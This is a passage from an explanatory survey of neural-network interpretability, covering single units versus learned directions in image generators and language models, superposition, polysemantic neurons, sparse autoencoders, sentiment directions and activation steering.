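
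|average difference| ÷ spread of the differences

so that the top channels were those that differed both a lot and consistently. Ten to thirty pictures were usually enough. In a test on three attributes, 20 examples put a correct channel in the top five over 92% of the time, if they searched only channels that act on the right part of the face.

| What the edit changes | Where it acts | Labels needed to find it |
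|---|---|---|
| About 20 units in one layer | chosen positions | a segmentation model, trained on labelled pixels |
| Normal to a boundary | whole image | a classifier, and 20,000 scored faces per attribute |
| Principal component | whole image, in all layers or some | none, but a person has to name it |
| One style channel | whole map, though the effect is often local | 10 to 30 examples of the attribute |

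Wu and colleagues edited gender, grey hair and lipstick in three ways, using a single channel, a direction from *InterFaceGAN* and a direction from *GANSpace*. They used a classifier to match the strength of the edits, then measured how much the scores for other attributes changed. Editing the single channel changed those scores the least for all three attributes and at every strength. With the directions, adding grey hair also added wrinkles or made the face look older, and adding lipstick sometimes changed who the person seemed to be.

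The channels also scored higher than w and z on a measure of how far each number affects only one attribute. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the channels scored 0.75, w scored 0.54 and z scored 0.31.

This is strong evidence that StyleGAN2 has good single-channel controls for some attributes, but the evidence doesn't cover all of them. Wu and colleagues looked for channels for 26 attributes and found at least one for 16. For the other ten, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", they found no channel that changed the attribute without changing something else. The head-to-head test used three attributes that have a single channel, so it can't show how channels would do on the other ten. Those may need a combination of channels, and Wu and colleagues name the search for directions over several channels as future work.

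The comparison also mixes two differences, because the channels and the directions belong to different spaces. There are 6,048 channels for the units' maps but only 512 numbers in w, so a direction in w can't change most channels independently. It also changes channels in every layer. A fairer test of units against directions would compare single channels with combinations of channels.

Faces may also be an easy case. In the face generator, 31% of the style channels consistently acted on one region, compared with 15% in the car generator and 8% in the bedroom generator.

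### Units and directions in diffusion models

Most image generators today are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into an image, often over many steps. *One-Step is Enough*, introduced earlier for its edits with sparse autoencoders, also compares the directions those autoencoders learn with single neurons in SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that generates images from text.

The test uses two descriptions that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same description with a bunny instead. The model generates both pictures from the same noise. The researchers then take the directions or neurons that are most active on the pig and least active on the bunny, and transfer their activity into the run that generates the bunny. They judge the result by how much the picture changed and how well it now fits the description of the pig. In each part of the network,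 they could choose from 5,120 learned directions or 51,200 neurons.

The comparison covered 296 pairs of images and nine kinds of edit, such as changing a colour, a material or the background. In eight of the nine kinds, edits made with the learned directions fitted the new description better than edits made with neurons, for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object. In one example, the object moved somewhere else instead of disappearing.

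Neurons still worked fairly well. So did a much simpler method, which replaced all of the bunny's activity with the pig's and needed no dictionary of directions. As the researchers transferred more learned directions at once, the results came closer to those of this simpler method. The main advantage of the learned directions seems to be finer control over what gets transferred.

Many of those edits used a lot of directions at once. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a single direction can do. A user types "red dress", and the program compares the text with the image patches that most activate each learned direction. It then adds the best-matching direction to the activations where the dress is. Comparing "red dress" with plain "dress" helps it find a direction for the colour rather than the garment.

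In 1,000 test edits by Xu and colleagues, one direction achieved up to 86% of the improvement that came from using the model's own activations for an image of the target. An ordinary user should expect less, because this was the best of several set-ups and used the best strength for each edit. In one case, doubling the strength made a dress no redder by their measure but nearly doubled the changes to the rest of the picture. They didn't test neurons, so their result doesn't show whether directions work better than units.

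Their method doesn't require a written label for each direction, but it depends on a model that has already learned to match text with images. *CASL* (2026) uses labels more directly, in training that ties individual units of a sparse autoencoder to named concepts. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the diffusion model, so the aim is again one unit per concept, but in a second network built for the purpose.

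## Why would a network spread concepts across units?

Some attributes in StyleGAN2 have a single channel that controls them cleanly, but others don't. The best-known explanation for this kind of difference is that a layer has to represent more concepts than it has units. The idea came from attempts to explain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

### Units that respond to several things

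A unit can respond to very different pictures without mixing concepts. In a version of AlexNet, the output unit for "grocery store" responds to rows of vegetables and to the store's front seen from the car park. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sorted the images that each unit responds to into clusters and generated one picture per cluster. In the hidden layers just before the output, some units looked like real mixtures. One seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, but it also responded to whales and sharks, so its concept may simply be "something underwater", or the clusters may have been impure. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other methods but still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

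Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a clearer case from InceptionV1, another image classifier. One of its units responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures generated to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit isn't detecting some shape that cats and cars share. They could make sense of most units they studied, but polysemantic ones like this were a serious obstacle to reading the network's algorithms from its weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

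CLIP is a model that scores how well a text fits an image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a single CLIP unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The Halle Berry cell in the human brain had responded to the same three kinds of input, but a face unit in InceptionV1 hardly responded to drawings or text. This generality can lead to errors. CLIP has a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and OpenAI got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing that unit to fire.

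In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged that 76% were interpretable, 18% were polysemantic and 6% made no sense yet. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a unit of their own. For example, the unit for Donald Trump also fires, more weakly, for Mike Pence. Whether a person gets a unit is partly chance, but also seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data. Trump was the only person with a unit in every CLIP model the team examined.

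### More concepts than units

A layer with n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than n concepts as directions, some of them must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks do it routinely. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that it was the likely cause of polysemantic units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) then demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

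The input to their model is a list x with one number per concept. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a smaller number of units, h, and tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the rectifier. Each column of W is one concept's direction, and Wᵀh measures how far h points along each of these directions. The biases, b, are constants added to the results. Training minimises the average of

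loss = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where I is the importance of each concept.

When the model had five units and 20 concepts that were always active, it gave the five most important concepts perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. When the concepts were *sparse*, meaning rarely active, it kept more than five by letting directions overlap, starting with those of the less important concepts. A version without the rectifier never kept more than five.

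The smallest case, with two concepts and one unit, shows why sharing a unit can reduce error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze concepts that are either on (1) or off (0), each on with probability p. If the unit stores one concept and ignores the other, the average squared error is p. The unit can instead go to +1 for one concept and −1 for the other, with one rectifier reading the positive values and another the negative ones. This fails only when both concepts are on, because they cancel out and the read-out misses both, giving an average error of 2p². With p = 0.1, sharing lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.02. If p is above 0.5, ignoring one concept gives a lower error.

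Without a rectifier, even the best read-out of the shared unit in this example explains only half the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are. A linear probe may therefore score poorly on a concept that the network's later layers can recover almost perfectly.

### Five concepts in two units

When Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five equally important concepts, each active 5% of the time, and gave it only two units, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Here are five such directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart:

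| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| tree | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| door | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| lamp | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 goes up for cats, cars and lamps and down for trees and doors. Unit 2 goes up for cars and trees and down for doors and lamps. Someone labelling the units one at a time would call both polysemantic.

Each concept can still be read. If only the cat is present, the activations are (1, 0), and multiplying them by each concept's direction gives 1 for cat, 0.31 for its neighbours car and lamp, and −0.81 for tree and door. A bias of −0.31 lowers the cat's value to 0.69 and the others to zero or less, and the rectifier sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the cat. Making every direction 1.2 times as long and the bias −0.45 would bring the cat's value back to 1 and keep the rest at zero. The trained models also used a slight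 negative bias and adjusted the lengths of their directions to compensate.

Trouble can start when two concepts are active at once:

| Present | Units 1 and 2 | Read-outs for cat, car, tree, door, lamp | After bias of −0.31 and rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| cat and car | (1.31, 0.95) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
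| cat and tree | (0.19, 0.59) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The read-out is correct for a cat beside a car, because their directions are neighbours. With a cat and a tree, the read-out misses both and shows a car that isn't there. Five of the ten possible pairs cause this kind of error. If each concept is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs, so the overlap rarely causes errors. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs.

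### Which concepts should get a unit of their own?

The units in this model are no more special than any other directions, since rotating the whole pentagon would leave the output unchanged. To give the units a special role, Elhage and colleagues applied a rectifier to the hidden layer as well. They trained such a network, with 40 units, to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. Each unit handled a single input when the inputs were dense. With sparser inputs, many units became polysemantic, but those for the most important inputs tended to still handle only one.

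Many of the mixed units had one main concept with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations would come from its main concept, while weaker ones could come from any of its concepts. The units that La Rosa and colleagues studied in a real image classifier behaved similarly.

The toy models also tended to give perpendicular directions to concepts that often appear together, and overlapping directions to concepts that rarely do. By that rule, a network could reasonably put cats' faces and the fronts of cars on one unit, since few photographs are close-ups of both.

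A concept should therefore be most likely to get its own unit if it is frequent, if it is useful for the task, and if the network applies a function to each unit separately. Sentiment in product reviews seems to meet all three conditions. Nearly every review is favourable or unfavourable, knowing which helps to predict the text, and an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately. But these conditions are an inference from toy models that were not recurrent, and some evidence doesn't fit them well. Donnelly and Roegiest found plenty of information about sentiment in the other units of the sentiment neuron's network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs only to classify sentiment, and found that they spread it over many units. These networks had little else to store, so a shortage of units can't be the reason.

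### Other reasons for mixed units

A unit that responds to several concepts is weak evidence of superposition, although *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a unit in a vision-language model that responds to both circles and squares and calls this strong evidence. In the rotated layer of trees and doors at the start, both units responded to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions were perpendicular and the layer had as many units as concepts. Shi and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoding method recover every concept to within a stated error. A list of things that activate a unit can't show that either condition is met.

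Units can also end up mixed by chance, even when a network has enough units for every concept. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that random starting weights can push several concepts towards the same unit, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations can then keep them there. If each of 100 concepts settles on one of 1,000 units at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of concepts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit. On average, about five pairs will share one, while some 900 units stay empty. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes polysemanticity as something that can arise in training even when performance doesn't depend on it.

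The same paper mentions a 2025 method by Hesse and colleagues that splits a polysemantic channel in an image network, one that responds to several concepts, into several channels with one concept each. It finds which earlier units feed the channel for each concept. This works only if the concepts come from different earlier units, so at least some polysemantic channels combine signals that were separate one layer earlier.

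A network may also spread a concept across several units for redundancy rather than for lack of space, since dropout seems to encourage backup copies. Similar concepts may also share units because sharing helps the network generalise, as Hinton and colleagues argued. That would explain the underwater unit and the overlap between Trump and Pence better than it would explain cats and cars sharing a unit.

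These explanations are compatible. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that methods for finding directions can find interpretable ones even without superposition, so their success doesn't prove that superposition is present.

### Tests on trained networks

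Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of open language models. Directions scattered evenly in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. The paper therefore predicts that if overlaps cause most of the errors in a model of width m, its loss should be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss. They fitted the loss to a power of 1/m and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

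But Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements of overlap cover only the last step of each model, which turns activations into scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Liu and colleagues treated each token as a concept. When a model has more tokens than dimensions, some of the tokens' directions must overlap, so finding overlap in the last step is not very surprising. It also doesn't show what happens in the middle layers.

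*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) attempts to count the concepts inside a network. It computes the entropy of a layer's activity across the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. If the activity is spread equally over k directions, the count is k. Shi and colleagues report that training networks to resist adversarial attacks raised the count when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network was small. The count's accuracy depends on the autoencoder, though, which may split one concept into several directions.

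Adversarial attacks offer a different kind of test, because when concepts overlap, an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many others. In the toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In a 2026 study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues made a small synthetic model wide enough to give each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks on it succeeded. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the attacks matched the overlaps between class directions more closely when information had to pass through a narrower layer. This is some of the better evidence that overlap has consequences, but in the vision transformers the link is only a correlation.

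*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) helps explain why the individual units of separately trained networks match poorly. Two networks can represent exactly the same concepts and still look dissimilar on standard measures, just because they mix those concepts differently. In the paper's experiments, comparing the directions found by sparse autoencoders recovered much of the similarity.

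Storing concepts in shared units is also easier than computing with them, and Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about whether networks learn to compute this way. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a rectifier to each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the inputs together in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

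Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task with a clean target. When the loss used squared errors, the network again served half the inputs and dropped the others. When the loss raised errors to the fourth power, which punishes large errors more heavily, each input used five to seven units and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs. So having more concepts than units doesn't by itself make a network spread concepts across them, and how heavily the loss punishes large errors also matters.

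### Is a direction enough?

Superposition treats a concept as a direction, with the distance along it giving the concept's strength. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, object that this ignores the effect of scale. In the layer with five concepts, if the cat has a strength of 2 instead of 1, the read-outs for car and lamp double to 0.62, and the bias of −0.31 no longer removes them. The read-out now includes a faint car and a faint lamp, even though the direction hasn't changed. In a real classifier, scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar changed the answer to "cheetah".

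Black and colleagues propose regions of activation space as the basic unit for describing a network. Each rectifier is either on or off for a given input, and the boundaries between on and off divide the space into *polytopes*, regions with flat sides. Inside one polytope no rectifier switches, so the rest of the network computes only weighted sums plus constants, and moving in a given direction has the same effect throughout. Crossing into the next polytope usually switches a single rectifier, so the network tends to treat activations in neighbouring polytopes alike, and on this view a concept is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

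They tested three predictions. As expected, clusters of nearby activations in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 mostly had one meaning each. Boundaries were also denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. The third prediction, that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where the boundaries are dense, was only partly right. There was a dense band of boundaries about halfway between the original activation and zero, but scaling activations up also changed the class in places with few boundaries.

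The objection is mathematically correct, but it seems to refine the idea of directions more than replace it. In the same experiments, directions found with a standard decomposition method mostly kept one meaning across many polytopes. Polytopes are also hard to work with, because their number grows exponentially with the number of units and Black and colleagues had no way to break a polytope description into separate concepts. They said they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

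Some concepts may not fit on a single straight line. Shi and colleagues cite recent studies of language models in which some quantities vary along a curve and some concepts take up several dimensions, though nobody knows how common this is. CLIP may contain an example. It can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no unit for the city and no neat combination of units such as "California" and "city". They guessed that the model encodes San Francisco as a direction or as "some other more complex manifold".

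## Did language-model research repeat the move from neurons to directions, and has it held?

Language-model research went through much the same stages as image research and involved some of the same people. Researchers found neurons that controlled something, tried to label every neuron automatically, got poor labels for nearly all of them, and turned to directions. But since 2025 several groups have gone back to neurons, and their results suggest that researchers gave up on them a little too early.

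### Neurons that control a translation

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues studied LSTMs that translate English into five other languages. (David Bau, who led network dissection, is a different researcher.) They wanted to find important neurons without choosing concepts in advance. They assumed that separately trained models learn the same useful things, so a neuron that closely matches one in another model is probably important.

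They ranked the 500 neurons in one layer by this measure and set some of them to zero. Zeroing the top 50 lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. They also ranked directions, and removing just five of them lowered the score by 15 points. This early study of neurons therefore found some evidence that directions were the more compact description, although the top directions mostly identified particular words.

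Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. But one neuron in an English-Arabic translation model was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular verbs like "held". It was also weakly positive on nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final "s". Most of the other translation models had a similar neuron. In two of three models that only copied English sentences, the closest match to this neuron had nothing to do with tense, which a model doesn't need to understand to copy a sentence.

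To change the tense of a translation, they set tense neurons to

μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the tense they had, μ₂ is its average for the tense they wanted, and β sets how far to move. A β of −1 gives exactly μ₂, and a more negative β overshoots it. If a neuron averages −0.2 on the past and 0.3 on the present, changing past to present with a β of −3 gives −0.2 + (−3) × (−0.5) = 1.3.

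In an English-Spanish translation model, changing neurons' activations turned past tense into present in up to 67% of cases and lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Switching between singular and plural worked at most 37% of the time and switching gender 21%, even with five neurons at once, and adding more neurons didn't help. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues suspect that the model spreads number and gender over more neurons than tense. Gender may also be hard to switch because a Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so the model had to find a synonym, such as the masculine "partidos" for the feminine "partes".

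Some of these interventions used values far outside the normal range. A standard LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, but changing the tense took a value of −20 in French and −50 in Chinese. In Spanish, pushing a neuron for grammatical number too far turned "the interested parties" into the singular but nonsensical "Gran útil".

### GPT-4 labels every neuron in GPT-2

A transformer alternates between *attention* blocks, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *MLP* blocks, which work on one token at a time. An MLP block reads the residual stream, computes a layer of neurons with an activation function on each, and adds a weighted sum of the results back to the stream. A language model's "neurons" are usually the ones in its MLP blocks.

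In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). The team included Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on the sentiment neuron, and Gabriel Goh, who had studied the units of CLIP. Their aim was close to network dissection's, but they had no fixed list of concepts. They gave GPT-4 text on which a neuron was active and had it write a short explanation. They then gave GPT-4 the explanation and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation on every token.

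The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the guesses are 0, 1, 9 and 0, the correlation is 0.99.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, or about one neuron in 300. The "vast majority" scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good scores were not very interesting. OpenAI suggested that many neurons represent several concepts, or concepts that people have no words for. GPT-4 also contributed to the low scores, since humans wrote better explanations.

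Even a good explanation covered only what a neuron responds to. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron firing on full stops might make a capital letter more likely or might be counting sentences.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of OpenAI's best explanations. They counted about 1,700 such explanations in total, somewhat more than OpenAI's "over 1,000". When a text fitted the explanation, the neuron fired 64% of the time, and when the neuron fired, the text fitted the explanation 50% of the time. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

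The scores didn't reflect these errors because each score was based on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts will include it about 0.5% of the time, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that scoring on this mix of top and random excerpts fails their sanity tests, while correlation over a full dataset passes.

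Huang and colleagues also tested for causation. For a neuron labelled "years", they gave the model sentences like "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a sentence about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across such tests, they found no evidence that the labelled neurons carried the concepts in their labels. The labels were therefore unreliable even for the best-explained half a percent of neurons, though those neurons may still have a role that the tests missed because other neurons carry the same information.

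### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, labelling the neurons is the wrong approach, and researchers should look for the directions that represent the concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions without being told what the concepts are. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one on a small transformer with a single MLP block of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

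They first ran the model on a large amount of text and recorded 8 billion lists of 512 activations. The autoencoder takes each list x and computes a strength f for each of its *features*, which are its learned directions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights that detects feature i, cᵢ is a threshold, and b is a fixed offset. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions d, each of length 1:

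x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights, thresholds, offset and directions to minimise

(squared distance between x and x′) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance makes the autoencoder preserve the information in the activations, and the penalty makes it do so with as few active features as possible.

The earlier layer with two units and five concepts shows why this can work. A car alone produced the activations (0.31, 0.95) in that layer. An autoencoder with one feature per unit would need strengths of 0.31 and 0.95 to reproduce them, for a penalty of 1.26λ. One with a feature along the car direction needs only a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. So when concepts are rare enough to appear mostly alone, the penalty favours features along the concepts' directions over features along single units.

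Suppose the autoencoder has learned all five directions, its detecting weights are 1.45 times those directions, and its thresholds are −0.45:

| Present | Activations | Active features | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (0.31, 0.95) | car 1.00 | (0.31, 0.95) |
| cat and tree | (0.19, 0.59) | car 0.45 | (0.14, 0.43) |

The autoencoder identifies the car correctly but incorrectly identifies a cat and a tree as a faint car. The layer's own read-out had the same error, and the autoencoder can't recover a distinction that the layer doesn't preserve.

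The researcher chooses the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained versions with 512 to 131,072 features and mostly studied one with 4,096. Of those, 168 never became active and another 292 hardly ever did. Someone still has to look at the remaining features and name them, as with principal components in GANs.

### Features compared with neurons

One of the features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the closest single neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone going through the 512 neurons one at a time would not have found the feature. An autoencoder for a second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a feature that matched it with a correlation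 of 0.91.

Bricken and colleagues chose examples like this because they were easy to check, so they also compared features with neurons more broadly. A rater scored samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activations, so the scores did not depend only on the strongest ones. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a guess about it.

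The rater was one of the paper's authors, but tests with Claude, Anthropic's language model, also favored features over neurons. In one test, Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and judged whether that feature or neuron makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that directions are much easier to interpret than neurons in this layer. But the layer is a fairly extreme case, because it had only 512 neurons to represent a very broad collection of text and so was probably more crowded than a layer in a large model.

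The Alignment Forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied OpenAI's scoring method to the same question. Learned features scored higher than both neurons and random directions, but the absolute scores were low. A feature with the simple label "the dollar sign symbol" scored only 0.38.

The features also missed part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with ones rebuilt from the features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. An autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5%, but that leaves 256 times as many features to interpret as there are neurons.

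It isn't clear how many features there should be. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger autoencoders split base64 further. This *feature splitting* revealed a distinction nobody had thought to look for, but it also means the method doesn't return one correct list of concepts.

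### Sentiment as a direction

The clearest comparison between a neuron and a direction concerns sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers. Their paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, is an early version of *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, mentioned earlier.

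They began with artificial film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and used five methods to find a direction for sentiment. The simplest was to subtract the average for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Three others were a linear probe, principal component analysis and a clustering method. The fifth, *distributed alignment search*, searched for the direction along which swapping activations between reviews most changes the model's answer.

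In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the methods evidently found roughly the same direction. The five directions had similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

The directions also worked on ordinary text. When GPT-4 classified the sentiment of the words that lay furthest along each direction, its labels matched the direction 78% to 89% of the time. In phrases such as "never fail", the negative word's value along the direction usually flipped by the tenth layer, so the direction reflects more than whether each word is good or bad on its own.

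| | Sentiment neuron (2017) | Sentiment direction (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one LSTM trained on product reviews | several transformers trained on general text |
| How found | largest weight in a classifier trained on labelled reviews | five methods, using a few dozen adjectives |
| Causal test | hold the unit at +1 or −1 while the model writes | swap, remove or add the direction |
| Measured effect | matching fake reviews rose from 63.2% to 70.7% on Amazon, with no gain on Yelp | removal cost 76% of above-chance accuracy |
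| Sentiment left without it | a new classifier did about as well | 24% of above-chance accuracy |

The 76% comes from a test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Tigges and colleagues took sentences that a Pythia model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction at every token and in every layer as the model read them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Chance is 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

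Nobody had run this kind of test on the sentiment neuron, which Donnelly and Roegiest removed only after the model had processed the text. In that respect the evidence for the direction is better. But the results in the last row of the table aren't directly comparable, because Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier on the remaining neurons, whereas the transformer used its existing weights. A new probe might still find plenty of information about sentiment in the other directions.

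"A single direction" is also a slight simplification, because each layer had its own direction and the test removed all of them. Distributed alignment search, which had trained on the model's answers, gave the best results. Swapping its direction in one layer flipped 53.5% of the model's answers on Treebank phrases, compared with 12% to 17% for the other four methods. Directions that work well for detecting sentiment may not work as well for changing it.

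Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase there. The 2017 sentiment neuron showed a similar pattern, with its value often jumping at the end of a sentence.

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction could split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility with a method that holds an event fixed, varies whether the description is positive or negative and how the sentiment is used, and looks for differences beyond a shared sentiment direction.

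### Steering and its rivals

Once researchers have a direction, they can steer a model by adding it to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α sets the strength. If h is (2, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and α is −5, then h′ is (−1, −3). The value along v falls from 2 to −3, and nothing changes at right angles to it.

Tigges and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a review that began "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it." As they subtracted more of the sentiment direction, the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. Making α too large would presumably have the same effect as the extreme values in the translation models.

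*AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines were better at steering than sparse autoencoders, which had seemed ideal because they supply thousands of directions at once. The autoencoders may have done worse because a feature that responds to a subject doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Network dissection had the same gap between what a unit responds to and what it does.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that *AxBench* had underrated the autoencoders. They used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and came close to the score of LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a model by training a small addition to its weights. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. It shows that the autoencoder's features already included good steering directions. But autoencoders were attractive because they find concepts without labels, and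 anyone who has labelled examples can also compute a direction from those examples, as Kim and colleagues did for images in 2017.

They also found that very sparse features may not be necessary for good steering. If this is correct, how easy a feature is to interpret is less closely linked to how useful it is for control.

### Were neurons measured in the wrong place?

While autoencoders were running into these problems, neurons turned out better than expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for *circuits*, the small parts of a model that account for its behaviour on a task. Most of their tests used subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should choose "does" rather than "do".

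To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation. They measured how much the model still preferred the right verb and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the preference for the right verb and "nothing" means that every component is at its average. If the whole model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone 3.8 and nothing 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also tested the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, which should destroy the preference.

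In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, a circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This circuit is about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

Earlier studies had found neurons much worse. Arora and colleagues give two reasons, and the main one is that those studies used the coordinates of the weighted sum that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, before the block mixes them, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

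One would expect this from network dissection's rotation test in vision. The activation function gives the neurons' axes a special role, and the weighted sum that follows mixes those axes, much as the random rotation did. So part of the case against neurons rested on the outputs of that sum, which are not neurons in the usual sense.

The remaining difference came from the method for ranking neurons. The usual method estimates a neuron's effect by averaging slopes over many steps, which is noisy in deep networks. A newer method replaces the model's curved functions with straight-line approximations and needs only one step. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to rank neurons and tested the circuits on the original model.

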